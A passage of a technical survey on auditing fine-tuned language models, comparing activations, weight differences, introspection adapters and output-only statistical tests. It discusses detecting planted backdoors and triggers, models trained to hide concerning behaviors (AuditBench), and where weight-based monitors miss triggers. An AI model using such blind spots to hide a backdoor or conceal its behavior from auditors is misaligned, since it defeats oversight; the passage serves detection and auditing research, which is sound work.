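Word attributions depend on a probe set that includes prompts involving the change. Activation differences can reveal a narrow fine-tune even when the text is unrelated to it, which is their main advantage when nobody knows what to look for. The OpenAI method lacks this advantage because it needs prompts that lead to both good and bad answers. Relevant prompts still help when comparing activations. Blasi Núñez and colleagues found that training a model to hide a word shifted its activations about three to five times as much on prompts about the word-hiding game as on neutral ones. Activation differences on unrelated text also don't show which words in a real prompt trigger the behavior, while word attributions address that question directly.

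Word attributions explain a particular output, so they are already linked to behavior, though imperfectly. Activation differences need a further test to show that they matter for behavior. Steering is one such test, and predicting side effects would be another. *Reviving Your MNEME* (Kassem, Shi and colleagues, 2025) used a crosscoder trained on general text to predict which school and university subjects a model would get worse at after unlearning hazardous knowledge. The accuracy was 92% to 98% for three models, compared with 47% for random guesses. The scoring may be too generous, though. In a similar test on a model trained to write insecure code, random guesses had a precision of 100%, which suggests that every subject counted as affected and that a method could have scored perfectly by naming them all.

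Comparing activations directly can take much less computation than Integrated Gradients. Reading the first five tokens of 10,000 texts in two versions takes 100,000 tokens of processing. Integrated Gradients with 100 steps processes as many for ten 50-token prompts in both versions, and needs backward passes as well. Comparing latents takes more preparation because each new pair of versions needs a new crosscoder, and Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues trained each of theirs on about 200 million tokens. Confirming the results by steering takes many graded answers. Vetter and colleagues graded 240 for each evaluation, so testing 100 latents at one strength would take 24,000.

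Word attributions can compare any two models, even with different architectures, as long as both can score the same response and the analyst groups tokens into words. Subtracting one model's activations from another's only makes sense if the models have a common origin, because the same position in two unrelated models' activations has no common meaning. Crosscoders can avoid this problem because they give each model its own encoder and directions. Jiralerspong and Bricken adapted them to compare independently trained models by reserving some latents for each model. According to Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, this method finds large, stable differences but isn't sensitive enough to detect subtle changes from fine-tuning. *SharedSAE* (2026) learns one dictionary for several language models, though it claims success only for the models it tested.

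Another option is to pass both models' written answers through a third model and compare the latents they activate there. This works for any two models and needs no access to their internals. When Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) tested the approach in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, it missed a model's trained assumption that its user was female, because that assumption hardly ever showed in the answers.

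## Comparing weights: reading a fine-tune from its parameters

A model's weights, unlike its activations, are the same for every input. Anyone who has both versions can therefore compute the difference in weights, ΔW = W_B − W_A, without running either model. This helps most when a behavior depends on a trigger that ordinary test prompts are unlikely to contain, as in Petrowitsch and colleagues' backdoor experiments.

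### Why the size of the difference says little

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Shadow-FT*, measured how far instruction tuning moves a model's weights:

relative gap = Σ abs(W_B − W_A) / [Σ abs(W_A) + Σ abs(W_B)]

For Llama 3.1 8B, the gap between the base model and its instruction-tuned version is 0.016. The denominator includes both versions, so the average change is about 3% of the average weight. Yet the tuned version follows instructions much better than the base model.

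The weight difference is small, but it does carry the fine-tuned behavior. *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer* (Lin, Balasubramanian and colleagues) added the weight difference from fine-tuning Llama 3.0 8B to the base version of Llama 3.1 8B. Accuracy on IFEval, a test of instruction following, rose by 46.9% without further training. An auditor can also add only part of a difference, using W_A + λΔW with λ between 0 and 1, as *Improving Instruct Models for Free* (2025) does. Measuring behavior at several values of λ would show how it changes as more of the difference is added.

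The size of a weight update is a poor guide to its effect, because the effect also depends on the update's direction. If a layer multiplies an activation a by W, an update ΔW changes the output by ΔWa. Suppose W has 4,096 rows and columns, and the update's size is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. For an activation of length 1, a random update of size 1 changes the output by only about 1/64. An update of the same size that acts along a single direction changes the output by 1 if the activation points that way, and by nothing if the activation is at right angles to it.

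Singular value decomposition separates these directions:

ΔW = Σ σᵢuᵢvᵢᵀ, so ΔWa = Σ σᵢ(vᵢ · a)uᵢ

Each vᵢ is a direction in the layer's input that the update responds to, uᵢ is the direction it adds to the output, and σᵢ is the strength of the effect. *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues, 2026) compared statistics of the weight updates in LoRA fine-tunes of three models. The update's size barely separated backdoored fine-tunes from clean ones, with AUCs of 0.57 to 0.61. The largest singular value's share of the total did better, at 0.75 to 0.83. A detector that combined 20 statistics classified all 100 test fine-tunes of each model correctly. But it had learned from 100 backdoored examples with the same two triggers, and an auditor facing an unfamiliar backdoor would have no such examples.

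Weight statistics also need a noise floor. Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, found a statistic that perfectly separated backdoored from clean fine-tunes of a 1.5-billion-parameter model. In a 7-billion-parameter model, its AUC was only 0.65, and the random seed affected it more than the number of poisoned examples did.

### Why the versions need a common ancestor

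Subtraction requires matrices of the same shape, which rules out most comparisons between a teacher and a smaller student. As with activations, the two models must also have a common origin. Suppose a network has two hidden units, one that responds to "refund" and one that responds to "lawyer". Swapping the units' positions, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, leaves every output unchanged but makes the weight difference large. Independent training runs order their units arbitrarily, so the difference between their weights is mostly meaningless. A fine-tune starts with the old version's order and usually keeps it.

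Someone unsure of a model's origin can test whether it shares an ancestor with another model. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) applied its tests to all 210 pairs of 21 open models and correctly identified every pair that had not been trained independently. The tests still worked when one model had been fine-tuned for a long time.

### Monitoring along the main directions

In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) use the leading singular vectors to detect unusual inputs while a model is running. In each layer, they take the 20 strongest output directions uᵢ from each of two weight differences, one in the attention block and one in the feed-forward block. They run the fine-tuned model on ordinary conversations and record the lowest and highest cosine similarity between its activations and each direction. They then flag any input that produces a similarity outside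 the recorded range for any direction.

The false-alarm rate has a simple upper bound. If a new ordinary input comes from the same source as n − 1 earlier ones, it has a 1/n chance of having the lowest value on a given direction and the same chance of having the highest. With t directions, the chance of a false alarm is therefore at most 2t/n, which is about 5% for 45,000 conversations and 40 directions in each of 29 layers. The measured rates are much lower, partly because one odd input can be extreme on many directions at once and partly because the monitor allows a small margin.

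The table shows how often the monitor flagged conversations that contained a backdoor trigger or a question about a topic the model had been trained to forget.

| Fine-tune | Flagged | False alarms on ordinary conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoor, LoRA, four models | 100% | 0.20% to 0.42% |
| Backdoor, LoRA, several alternative triggers | 66.7% | 0.24% |
| Backdoor, full fine-tuning, two trigger types | 100% | 0.56% to 0.59% |
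| Backdoor, full fine-tuning, several alternative triggers | 93.3% | 0.60% |
| Backdoor, reinforcement learning, five models | 99.8% | 0.70% |
| Unlearning, Harry Potter | 91.0% | 1.79% |
| Unlearning, hazardous biology and hacking | 36.2% | 0.74% |
| Unlearning, harmful content | 95.4% | 0.90% |

Zhong and Raghunathan summarise the backdoor results as 93% to 100%, which leaves out the 66.7% result. They suspect the monitor missed these triggers because the triggers contained "2024" and "OpenAI", which are common in the ordinary conversations. But when they retrained the model with invented trigger words, the rate rose only to 69.7%, so common words explain little of the shortfall.

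On the five models trained by reinforcement learning, the monitor clearly beat a simpler method that measures how much the two versions' activations differ. With false alarms held to 2%, the simpler method caught between 12% and 97% of the triggered prompts, depending on the model. The fully fine-tuned models are an easier test, since half of their 1,252 training examples contained a trigger. A backdoor that made up a small part of a broad update might not appear among the 20 strongest directions. The monitor also skips the last three layers, so it could miss a change confined to them, such as a change to refusals.

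The directions come from the weights alone, but the ranges come from conversations, so the method depends on which conversations are used. Monitoring requires ordinary conversations that don't contain the trigger, because otherwise the normal range would already include it. But the conversations must contain the relevant behavior if the goal is to find out what a direction represents.

To interpret directions, Zhong and Raghunathan ran a million conversations through three instruction-tuned models and had GPT-5.1 describe the ten conversations at each extreme. For Qwen 2.5 7B, 26 descriptions mentioned emoji, compared with one for OLMo 7B and two for Llama 3.1 8B. On 50 prompts where emoji would be appropriate, Qwen used them in 50% of its responses, OLMo in 26% and Llama in 6%. Qwen's lead fits the descriptions, but OLMo used emoji about four times as often as Llama even though fewer of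 its descriptions mentioned them. Without the same test on the base models, it is unclear how much of the emoji use came from fine-tuning.

### Training a model to describe its own update

*Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (Goel, Kim and colleagues, 2026) introduced Diff Interpretation Tuning (DIT), which directly produces a description of how a fine-tune changed a model. The researchers make many fine-tunes of one model, each with a known change. They then train a single LoRA adapter that can be added to any of these fine-tunes to make it correctly answer a question about its change.

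The first task used 4,760 fine-tunes, 4,660 to train the adapter and 100 to test it. Each fine-tune brought up one topic, such as the NBA, only when the prompt began with a code containing three secret digits. The adapter had to answer "What topic were you trained on?" without seeing the code. In the second task, each fine-tune had learned 100 news stories that all expanded on one headline, and the adapter had to state the headline. This task used 8,760 fine-tunes for training and 100 for testing. A grading model scored answers from 1 to 5. For comparison, another model guessed the topic or headline from the fine-tune's replies to 20 questions, also without the code.

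| Fine-tune of Qwen3-4B | DIT | 20 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden topic, LoRA | 4.76 | 1.38 |
| Hidden topic, unfamiliar kind of trigger | 4.66 | 1.69 |
| Hidden topic, full fine-tuning | 2.75 | 1.39 |
| News, adapter trained on news | 4.22 | 1.98 |
| News, adapter trained on topics | 1.25 | 1.98 |

The result for hidden topics is impressive because ordinary questions revealed almost nothing. The news task was easier to solve by other means, since asking the fine-tune for a short news story and summarising the story scored 3.65.

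The most serious failure is in the last row, where an adapter trained on one kind of change was useless for another, so an auditor would have to guess the kind of change in advance. Performance also dropped on fully fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-4B but stayed high for Gemma3-4B (4.58). Qwen still had the hidden behavior, since 20 questions that included the code scored 4.53.

DIT failed to find the triggers. The adapters that Goel and colleagues trained to report the secret digits got 0 of 100 right on each of five models, no better than guessing. The researchers suggest that a model may be able to describe a behavior just by activating it, while naming the trigger requires working backward through whatever detects it.

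In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) addressed the failure to generalize by training on more varied behaviors and a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B. They tested the adapter on AuditBench, a set of 56 models with concerning behaviors they had been trained not to admit. An investigator agent, allowed ten guesses per model, identified the behavior 59% of the time with the adapter and 53% of the time with the next-best tool.

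The adapter was tested on nine models trained to answer harmful requests written in a cipher. Its reports revealed the loss of refusals at least once for seven of the models, but never mentioned the cipher. Shenoy and colleagues also report a high false-positive rate, because the adapter tends to attribute behaviors from its own training set to models that lack them. An auditor should therefore run it on placebo fine-tunes before trusting its report about a suspect one.

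### Side effects that nobody intended

Researchers deliberately planted the behaviors in these studies, but ordinary fine-tuning can also weaken safety by accident. In *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) collected 213 fine-tunes of Qwen3-14B and Gemma3-12B from Hugging Face. They scored each fine-tune and its original model on 1,523 harmful prompts in 13 safety categories, such as cyberattacks and fraud. They then trained adapters to report whether a fine-tune had become safer, riskier or neither in a given category.

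A LoRA fine-tune keeps its update separate from the original weights, so their Delta-Aware Introspection Adapter (DAIA) can receive both the original weights' output, W_A x, and the update's output, ΔWx, at each layer. A standard adapter receives only x. The table gives accuracy in percent on fine-tunes outside the adapters' training data. "New categories" are the four categories that the researchers also held out of training.

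| Method | Qwen, familiar categories | Gemma, familiar categories | Qwen, new categories | Gemma, new categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 33.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| Always the commonest training answer | 64.6 | 53.7 | 48.4 | 51.0 |
| Asking the fine-tune directly | 12.9 | 29.4 | 22.3 | 31.8 |
| Classifier on activations | 66.4 | 50.9 | 45.0 | 47.1 |
| Standard adapter | 71.6 | 52.7 | 47.0 | 43.6 |
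| DAIA | 72.6 | 60.6 | 56.3 | 51.9 |

DAIA is the most accurate in every column, but it beats always giving the most common answer by only about 1 to 8 percentage points. For Gemma on new categories, its macro-F1, which weights the three answers equally, was 26.3, compared with 31.3 for random guessing. DAIA therefore probably gave one answer most of the time. The test set contains only about 21 fine-tunes, split between the two models. These results suggest that a fine-tune's internals contain some information about unintended side effects, but the adapter is far from replacing the safety tests that produced its training labels.

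### A change that the probe set cannot show

As in the earlier investment example, attributions stay the same when no input in the probe set involves the part of the model that changed, but the weights differ. In another invented example, a model scores an input as a weighted sum of three features, and the third is a trigger that never occurs in the probe set. The baseline is zero, so occlusion, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients give the same attributions as each other.

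| | Weights | Attributions for (1, 1, 0) | Score | Attributions for (1, 1, 1) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version A | 2, 3, 0 | 2, 3, 0 | 5 | 2, 3, 0 | 5 |
| Version B | 2, 3, 8 | 2, 3, 0 | 5 | 2, 3, 8 | 13 |
| Difference | 0, 0, 8 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 8 | 8 |

Adding more probe inputs without the trigger would not help, but the weight difference is 8 whichever inputs are used. Plain gradients would also reveal this change, because the slope for the third feature rises from 0 to 8 even where the feature is absent. They would fail if the trigger needed two features together, as in 8 × max(0, x₃ + x₄ − 1), because the slope is zero when both features are 0.

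The weights in this example have labels, so it is obvious which inputs the update affects. In a language model, most weights multiply activations that have no labels, and fine-tuning changes many weights at once. A nonzero difference in the weights does not show which prompts will produce different responses, or whether any prompt that people write will. Attributions provide part of this information once the probe set includes a relevant prompt.

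An auditor could therefore use the weight difference to choose the prompts. They could run the old version on a large pool of text and calculate the length of ΔWa at each layer to find where the update has the largest immediate effect. In the example, ΔWa is 0 for (1, 1, 0) and 8 for (1, 1, 1), so the input with the trigger would rank first. The auditor could then add the highest-ranked texts to the probe set and compute delta-attributions on them to see which words are responsible. This search would miss a trigger that was an arbitrary code absent from the pool, though an adapter like Goel and colleagues' might still identify the behavior.

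## Testing outputs alone

A behavioral regression test needs only a model's outputs, whereas comparing attributions, activations or weights requires access to its internals. Developers run the new version on chosen inputs and check that it hasn't become worse or changed in some unwanted way. An attribution profile takes more computation and is harder to interpret, so it is worth computing only if it provides information that these tests don't.

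### Fixed test suites and negative flips

The simplest approach is to rerun the same test cases after every update. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends a small, frozen suite that covers a product's main tasks and past failures. Developers run it whenever the model version, prompt templates or underlying documents change. The new replies may be worded differently from the old ones, but they must not contain new factual errors, weaker refusals, more leaks of sensitive data or more bias.

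Specific checks can find problems that an overall score hides. In a small manual trial, *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) found that some versions of Anthropic's Claude added explanations to prompts that asked for code only, and that one wrote JavaScript instead of Python. A database function from Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one the next day. The paper suggests that an unannounced change to the provider's infrastructure may be the cause, but randomness in the model's replies could also explain a single failure.

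A negative flip is an input that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong et al., 2020) defines the negative flip rate as the share of all inputs that are negative flips. The paper compares two image classifiers with the same architecture and training data but different starting weights. Both classified 78.3% of the ImageNet test photos correctly, but on 10.4% of the photos only one of them was right. Since their accuracies are equal, each was right on half of those photos, so replacing one classifier with the other would produce negative flips on 5.2% of all photos without changing accuracy. That 5.2% is also a noise floor, because it comes from the difference in starting weights alone.

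Compression has a similar effect on language models. In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) tested six ways of storing models' weights at lower precision. Accuracy changed by at most 2%, but up to 13.6% of answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. An answer is most likely to change when the model gives its two most probable options similar probabilities. This is more common for wrong answers, so they change more often than right ones, which helps explain why gains and losses roughly cancel.

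Chat models usually pick each token at random from the probabilities they compute, so the same version can answer a question correctly once and wrongly the next time. In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) asked Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B the same 2,000 multiple-choice questions, each ten times. Average accuracy rose from 37.0% to 38.6%. By Cacioli's criterion, the newer version was reliably better on 11.0% of the questions and reliably worse on 10.3%. Comparing a single, non-random answer to each question from each version missed 42% of these changes, and 25% of the changes it found were not reliable.

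The criterion is too loose, though, because it counts a difference of two correct answers in ten as reliable for every question. Two versions that each have a 50% chance of answering a question correctly will differ by at least that much about half the time. They would differ by four or more only about 12% of the time, and 71% of the changes were that large, so many of the changes are probably real.

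One failed test case is therefore weak evidence of a regression. *CASPER* (2026) takes up an earlier proposal to test slices, which are groups of related inputs on which a model does uniformly well or badly. Averaging results over a slice reduces the effect of chance failures on single inputs, and can still show a drop that the overall score would hide.

### A test that can run continuously

Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, developed a statistical test for auditors who can see only a model's replies. They presented it at the ICLR conference in 2025. It needs a scoring function that rates each reply from 0 to 1, for example by how toxic it is. Over many prompts, the scores of version A form a distribution P_A and those of version B a distribution P_B. The null hypothesis is that these are close:

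H₀: D(P_A, P_B) ≤ ε

where ε is the tolerance, the largest difference that the auditor is willing to ignore. The distance D is

D(P_A, P_B) = largest average of φ(score of A's reply) − φ(score of B's reply)

where φ can be any function that a small neural network of a given design can compute, with values limited to between −½ and ½. The distance can reflect a change in the shape of the distribution as well as in its average. This matters for safety, because a model's average toxicity could stay the same while its worst replies became worse.

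To test the hypothesis, imagine an auditor who starts with a stake of 1 and bets that the versions differ. After each prompt, the stake is multiplied by

[1 + φ(score of A's reply) − φ(score of B's reply)] / e^ε.

The network learns φ from earlier prompts only, so the auditor places each bet before seeing the result. The auditor rejects the null hypothesis if the stake ever reaches 1/α, which is 20 for a 5% false-alarm rate.

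Suppose the tolerance is zero, every reply scores 1 (toxic) or 0 (not toxic), and the network has learned φ(1) = −0.4 and φ(0) = 0. If only the new version's reply is toxic, the stake is multiplied by 1.4. If only the old version's reply is toxic, it is multiplied by 0.6. Otherwise it stays the same. Nine prompts of the first kind and none of the second multiply the stake by 1.4⁹ = 20.7, which is enough to reject. If the two versions are equally toxic, both kinds of disagreement are equally likely, and their average factor is (1.4 + 0.6)/2 = 1.

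The guarantee against false alarms follows from that average. By Ville's inequality, a stake that starts at 1, never becomes negative and doesn't grow on average has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. The auditor can therefore check the stake after every prompt and stop at any time. Repeated checks with an ordinary 5% test would raise the chance of a false alarm above 5%. With a tolerance above zero, the average factor is at most (1 + ε)/e^ε, which is no more than 1, so the guarantee holds for any difference within the tolerance.

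The table shows the main results with a false-alarm limit of 5%. For the first row, the researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on unsafe replies and saved ten checkpoints.

| Comparison | Tolerance | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity, Llama 3 8B and its unsafe checkpoints | 0 | Almost 80% detection within 2,000 prompts, even for the checkpoints closest to the original |
| Toxicity, one model with different sampling seeds | 0 | False alarms in fewer than 5% of runs of up to 4,000 prompts |
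| Toxicity, Llama 3 8B and five versions tuned on unrelated tasks | 0.0038 | Detection in every run of up to 4,000 prompts |
| Translation, Llama 3 8B and Aya-23-8B | 0.0072 | Detection in nearly all runs after 100 prompts |
| Translation, Llama 3 70B and Aya-23-35B | 0.0604 | No detection in ten runs of up to 600 prompts |

More heavily altered checkpoints took fewer prompts to detect. Richter and colleagues say detection takes hundreds of prompts, which fits most of these results, but the smallest changes took more. The translation result after 100 prompts comes from an easy case, because Aya is a different model built for many languages. Its translations had an average overlap score of 0.297 with reference translations, compared with 0.168 for Llama.

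The last row shows how much the result depends on the tolerance. For translation, the researchers set it to the amount Llama's own scores changed when they added worked examples to the prompt. In the 70B model, the examples raised the average from 0.079 to 0.121, almost as high as Aya's 0.123. The test therefore did not flag a difference of more than 50% between the two models. A tolerance is meant to allow some differences, but an auditor who chose it carelessly could miss a serious regression.

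The false-alarm check compares a model with itself, so it does not measure how much retraining alone changes the scores. Two copies trained with different seeds are different models, and with zero tolerance the test should eventually tell them apart if their scores differ at all. An auditor could set the tolerance, ε, to the typical distance between retrained copies. However, Richter and colleagues found that the estimated distance for some checkpoints kept rising as the network received more data, so a tolerance estimated from too few prompts may be too strict.

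The paper also acknowledges that the test isn't suited to isolated changes such as backdoors, and that some important behaviors, including deception, have no reliable scoring function.

### How many prompts a test needs

When the behavior is a simple yes or no, the auditor can calculate the number of prompts in advance. Suppose the old version refuses 5% of harmless requests and the auditor wants to detect a rise to 8%. If each version receives its own random sample, the number of prompts per version is

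n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p_A(1 − p_A) + p_B(1 − p_B)] / (p_B − p_A)².

The value 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% level, and 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the rise. This gives n = 7.84 × (0.0475 + 0.0736) / 0.0009, or about 1,055 prompts per version.

Giving both versions the same prompts usually reduces this number. Some requests are more likely than others to provoke a refusal from either version, and this shared variation cancels when the auditor compares the two replies to each prompt. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, gives the formula for this design, which replaces the sum in square brackets with

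p_A(1 − p_A) + p_B(1 − p_B) − 2ρ√[p_A(1 − p_A)p_B(1 − p_B)]

where ρ is the correlation between the two versions' refusals. For the rise from 5% to 8%, it gives these numbers:

| Correlation | Only the old version refuses | Only the new version refuses | Prompts needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.6% | 7.6% | 1,055 |
| 0.5 | 1.6% | 4.6% | 540 |
| 0.78, the highest possible | 0% | 3.0% | 254 |

XSTest has 250 safe prompts, so even in the best case it is slightly too small for this purpose. In 40 comparisons from a public leaderboard, Kotawala found that pairing reduced the required sample size by a median factor of 2.15. Multiplying the output of several common calculators by 1 − ρ overstates this saving, because the result is half the correct number. Near-duplicate prompts also provide less information than independent ones. As with attributions, adding prompts does not remove seed noise,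 so a significant rise in one copy might not recur after retraining.

### Could a continuous score need fewer?

Counting refusals discards information, because a prompt whose refusal probability rises from 1% to 40% usually looks unchanged. *Checking assumptions*, a paper on measuring sex and gender in health research, notes that splitting a continuous measure at its median can reduce statistical power as much as discarding 36% of the data. A split further from the median loses more power, and a refusal rate of 5% or 8% puts the split far from the median.

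In an invented example, the log-odds of refusal are normally distributed across prompts, and the model refuses when they exceed a threshold. If an update raises the log-odds by 0.24 standard deviations on every prompt, the refusal rate rises from 5% to 8%. With a separate sample of prompts for each version, comparing average log-odds would detect this shift with 2 × 7.84 / 0.24², or about 270 prompts per version. That is roughly a quarter of the 1,055 needed to compare refusal rates.

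The advantage depends on the kind of change. Suppose the update instead raises the scores of 3% of the prompts by three standard deviations and leaves the rest unchanged. The refusal rate rises to 7.6%, which takes about 1,400 prompts per version to detect. The average score moves by 0.09 standard deviations, which takes about 2,200 prompts per version. Uneven measurement error can also favour a yes-or-no measure. In simulations based on a scale for patients' response to lithium, *Asymmetrical reliability of the Alda score favours a dichotomous representation* found that splitting the scale into two categories gave more statistical power when the scale was more reliable at one end than at the other.

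These arguments support using the target score, which takes only one forward pass for a refusal opening, but they do not yet support using attributions. Completeness means that the two versions' scores for a prompt and its baseline already determine the sum of its delta-attributions. Attributions can add information only if the update changes how the score divides among the parts of the prompt, as in the earlier example of two versions that refused equally often but relied on "kill" to different degrees. A single delta-attribution would reveal that difference, which would not show up however many times the same requests were tested.

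Tests on continuous outputs can be very sensitive. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, compared the average log-probabilities of a single output token over time. Their test detected changes as small as one step of fine-tuning, at about a thousandth of the cost of existing methods. But this kind of monitoring aims to detect any change, not only changes that matter. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) defines the null hypothesis for such monitoring as identical parameters, which every real update violates. An attribution statistic that needed few prompts because it reacted to every fine-tune would be equally unhelpful for deciding whether to release a model.

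A fair experiment would use updates with known effects, such as a rise in refusals from 5% to 8%, and placebo fine-tunes that leave the rate unchanged, each trained with several seeds. Researchers would compare refusal counts, average target scores and an attribution statistic on the same prompts. They would set each method's threshold to flag at most 5% of the placebos, then measure how many prompts the method needs to detect 80% of the real shifts. None of the studies discussed so far makes this comparison.

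The experiment should also compare how much computation each method takes. For a 50-token prompt, Integrated Gradients with 100 steps processes 5,000 tokens forward and as many backward, while reading the prompt and writing a 100-token reply takes about 150 tokens. Even if attribution needed only a quarter as many prompts, it would still take more computation. It could still be worthwhile when prompts are scarce or people must grade the replies.

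A related question is whether attributions could predict which individual answers will get worse. In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, Sheng and Lu (2026) tested whether other signals could predict these negative flips, where the old version answers correctly and the new one doesn't, in updates of four model families. In one update, the old version correctly named the blue whale as the loudest animal on Earth, and the new one chose the howler monkey. Sheng and Lu first predicted negative flips from the new version's confidence in its answer, then checked whether adding another signal improved the prediction.

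On the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU-Pro, confidence alone had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.85 among questions the old version had answered correctly. Without knowing which questions those were, the AUROC fell to between 0.59 and 0.63. Adding a measure of how widely the model spread its attention rarely helped. On programming tasks, comparing the probabilities that the two versions assigned to the new version's reply helped most often, but no signal was best in every case. Sheng and Lu did not test attributions, but the same procedure could test the L1 size of the delta-attribution. It would have to improve on confidence, which takes almost no computation.

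### Asking a language model what changed

For the tests above, someone must choose a behavior to measure. Another approach is to give a language model pairs of replies and ask it to describe the differences. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) shows a model about 20 pairs at a time, then tests each proposed difference statistically on prompts the model has not seen. The separate prompts are essential because a model can find some chance pattern in any 20 pairs.

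In February 2026, Kempf and colleagues compared this kind of simple baseline with the sparse-autoencoder method mentioned earlier, which compares the latents that the replies activate in a third model. Both methods used replies to 1,000 prompts from real conversations. In the baseline, Gemini 2.5 Flash listed the differences within each pair of replies. The researchers grouped similar differences, and Gemini summarised each group as one hypothesis, such as "uses more tables". A judge model then compared the replies to 500 new prompts without knowing which version the hypothesis favoured. Two of the metrics come from its verdicts:

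frequency = prompts where the behavior appears / all prompts

accuracy = prompts where the predicted version shows it more / prompts where the behavior appears

Three other models rated each hypothesis from 1 to 5 for how interesting and how abstract it was. The last metric, the acceptance rate, is the share of hypotheses that the judge confirmed on the original 1,000 prompts.

The baseline and the sparse-autoencoder method had broadly similar accuracy, frequency and interestingness. The baseline's hypotheses were more abstract, with average ratings of 3.8 to 4.3 compared with 2.4 to 3.5, and its acceptance rate was usually higher. For two releases of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, the baseline detected more tables in the newer one's replies, while the sparse-autoencoder method detected more vertical bars and hyphens, the characters that form tables. By direct count, tables appeared in 13.9% of the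 newer release's replies and 0.7% of the older one's.

The two methods' results do not match exactly. On the Gemini releases, the only ordinary update in the study, the sparse-autoencoder method averaged 72.3% accuracy and the baseline averaged 63.4%. For a model trained on risky financial advice, both methods found the harmful advice, but only the baseline's results included the drop in average reply length from 496 tokens to 68. The baseline's hypothesis about harmful advice was 100% accurate but had a frequency of only 3.4%, or about 17 of the 500 prompts. The harmful advice was the most important difference, but an auditor who kept only the most frequent ones would have discarded it.

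The judge is a weak point, since it was the same Gemini model that had written the baseline's hypotheses. It was also inconsistent on one question the researchers examined closely, classifying one travel article as assuming a female reader and another as neutral, although both recommended modest clothing "especially for women". The metrics also cover only the differences a method proposes, so they don't measure how many it misses.

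### What the inputs leave out

Output tests measure the behavior that people care about, so a clear rise in harmful replies matters without further evidence. But these tests cover only the inputs tried. If 1,000 random prompts produce no harmful replies, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3% (the upper end of a 95% interval), which is 3,000 in every million conversations. If a trigger occurs in one conversation in 100,000, a random sample of 1,000 has about a 1% chance of containing it.

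Whether a test reveals a change depends on the prompt's wording as well as its subject. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) studied models that judge whether a document answers a search query. For nearly all model families, updates caused far more regressions with one standard prompt for this task than with another. In Kempf and colleagues' tests, the model trained to assume that its user was female showed this clearly when asked what to wear to a wedding, but only 57 of the 1,000 prompts were well suited to revealing the assumption.

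Attributions can reveal a change before replies to the same prompts do, but they can also raise false alarms, for example because of seed noise. To find out how often these warnings are right, researchers could save checkpoints during fine-tuning, note when the attribution profile first moves beyond the noise floor, and check whether new failures follow on separate prompts. Comparing average target scores from the same checkpoints would show whether this simpler measure detects the change just as early.

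Neither approach would detect a hidden trigger if no test prompt contained it, so the weight-based search for prompts described in the previous section could help with both.
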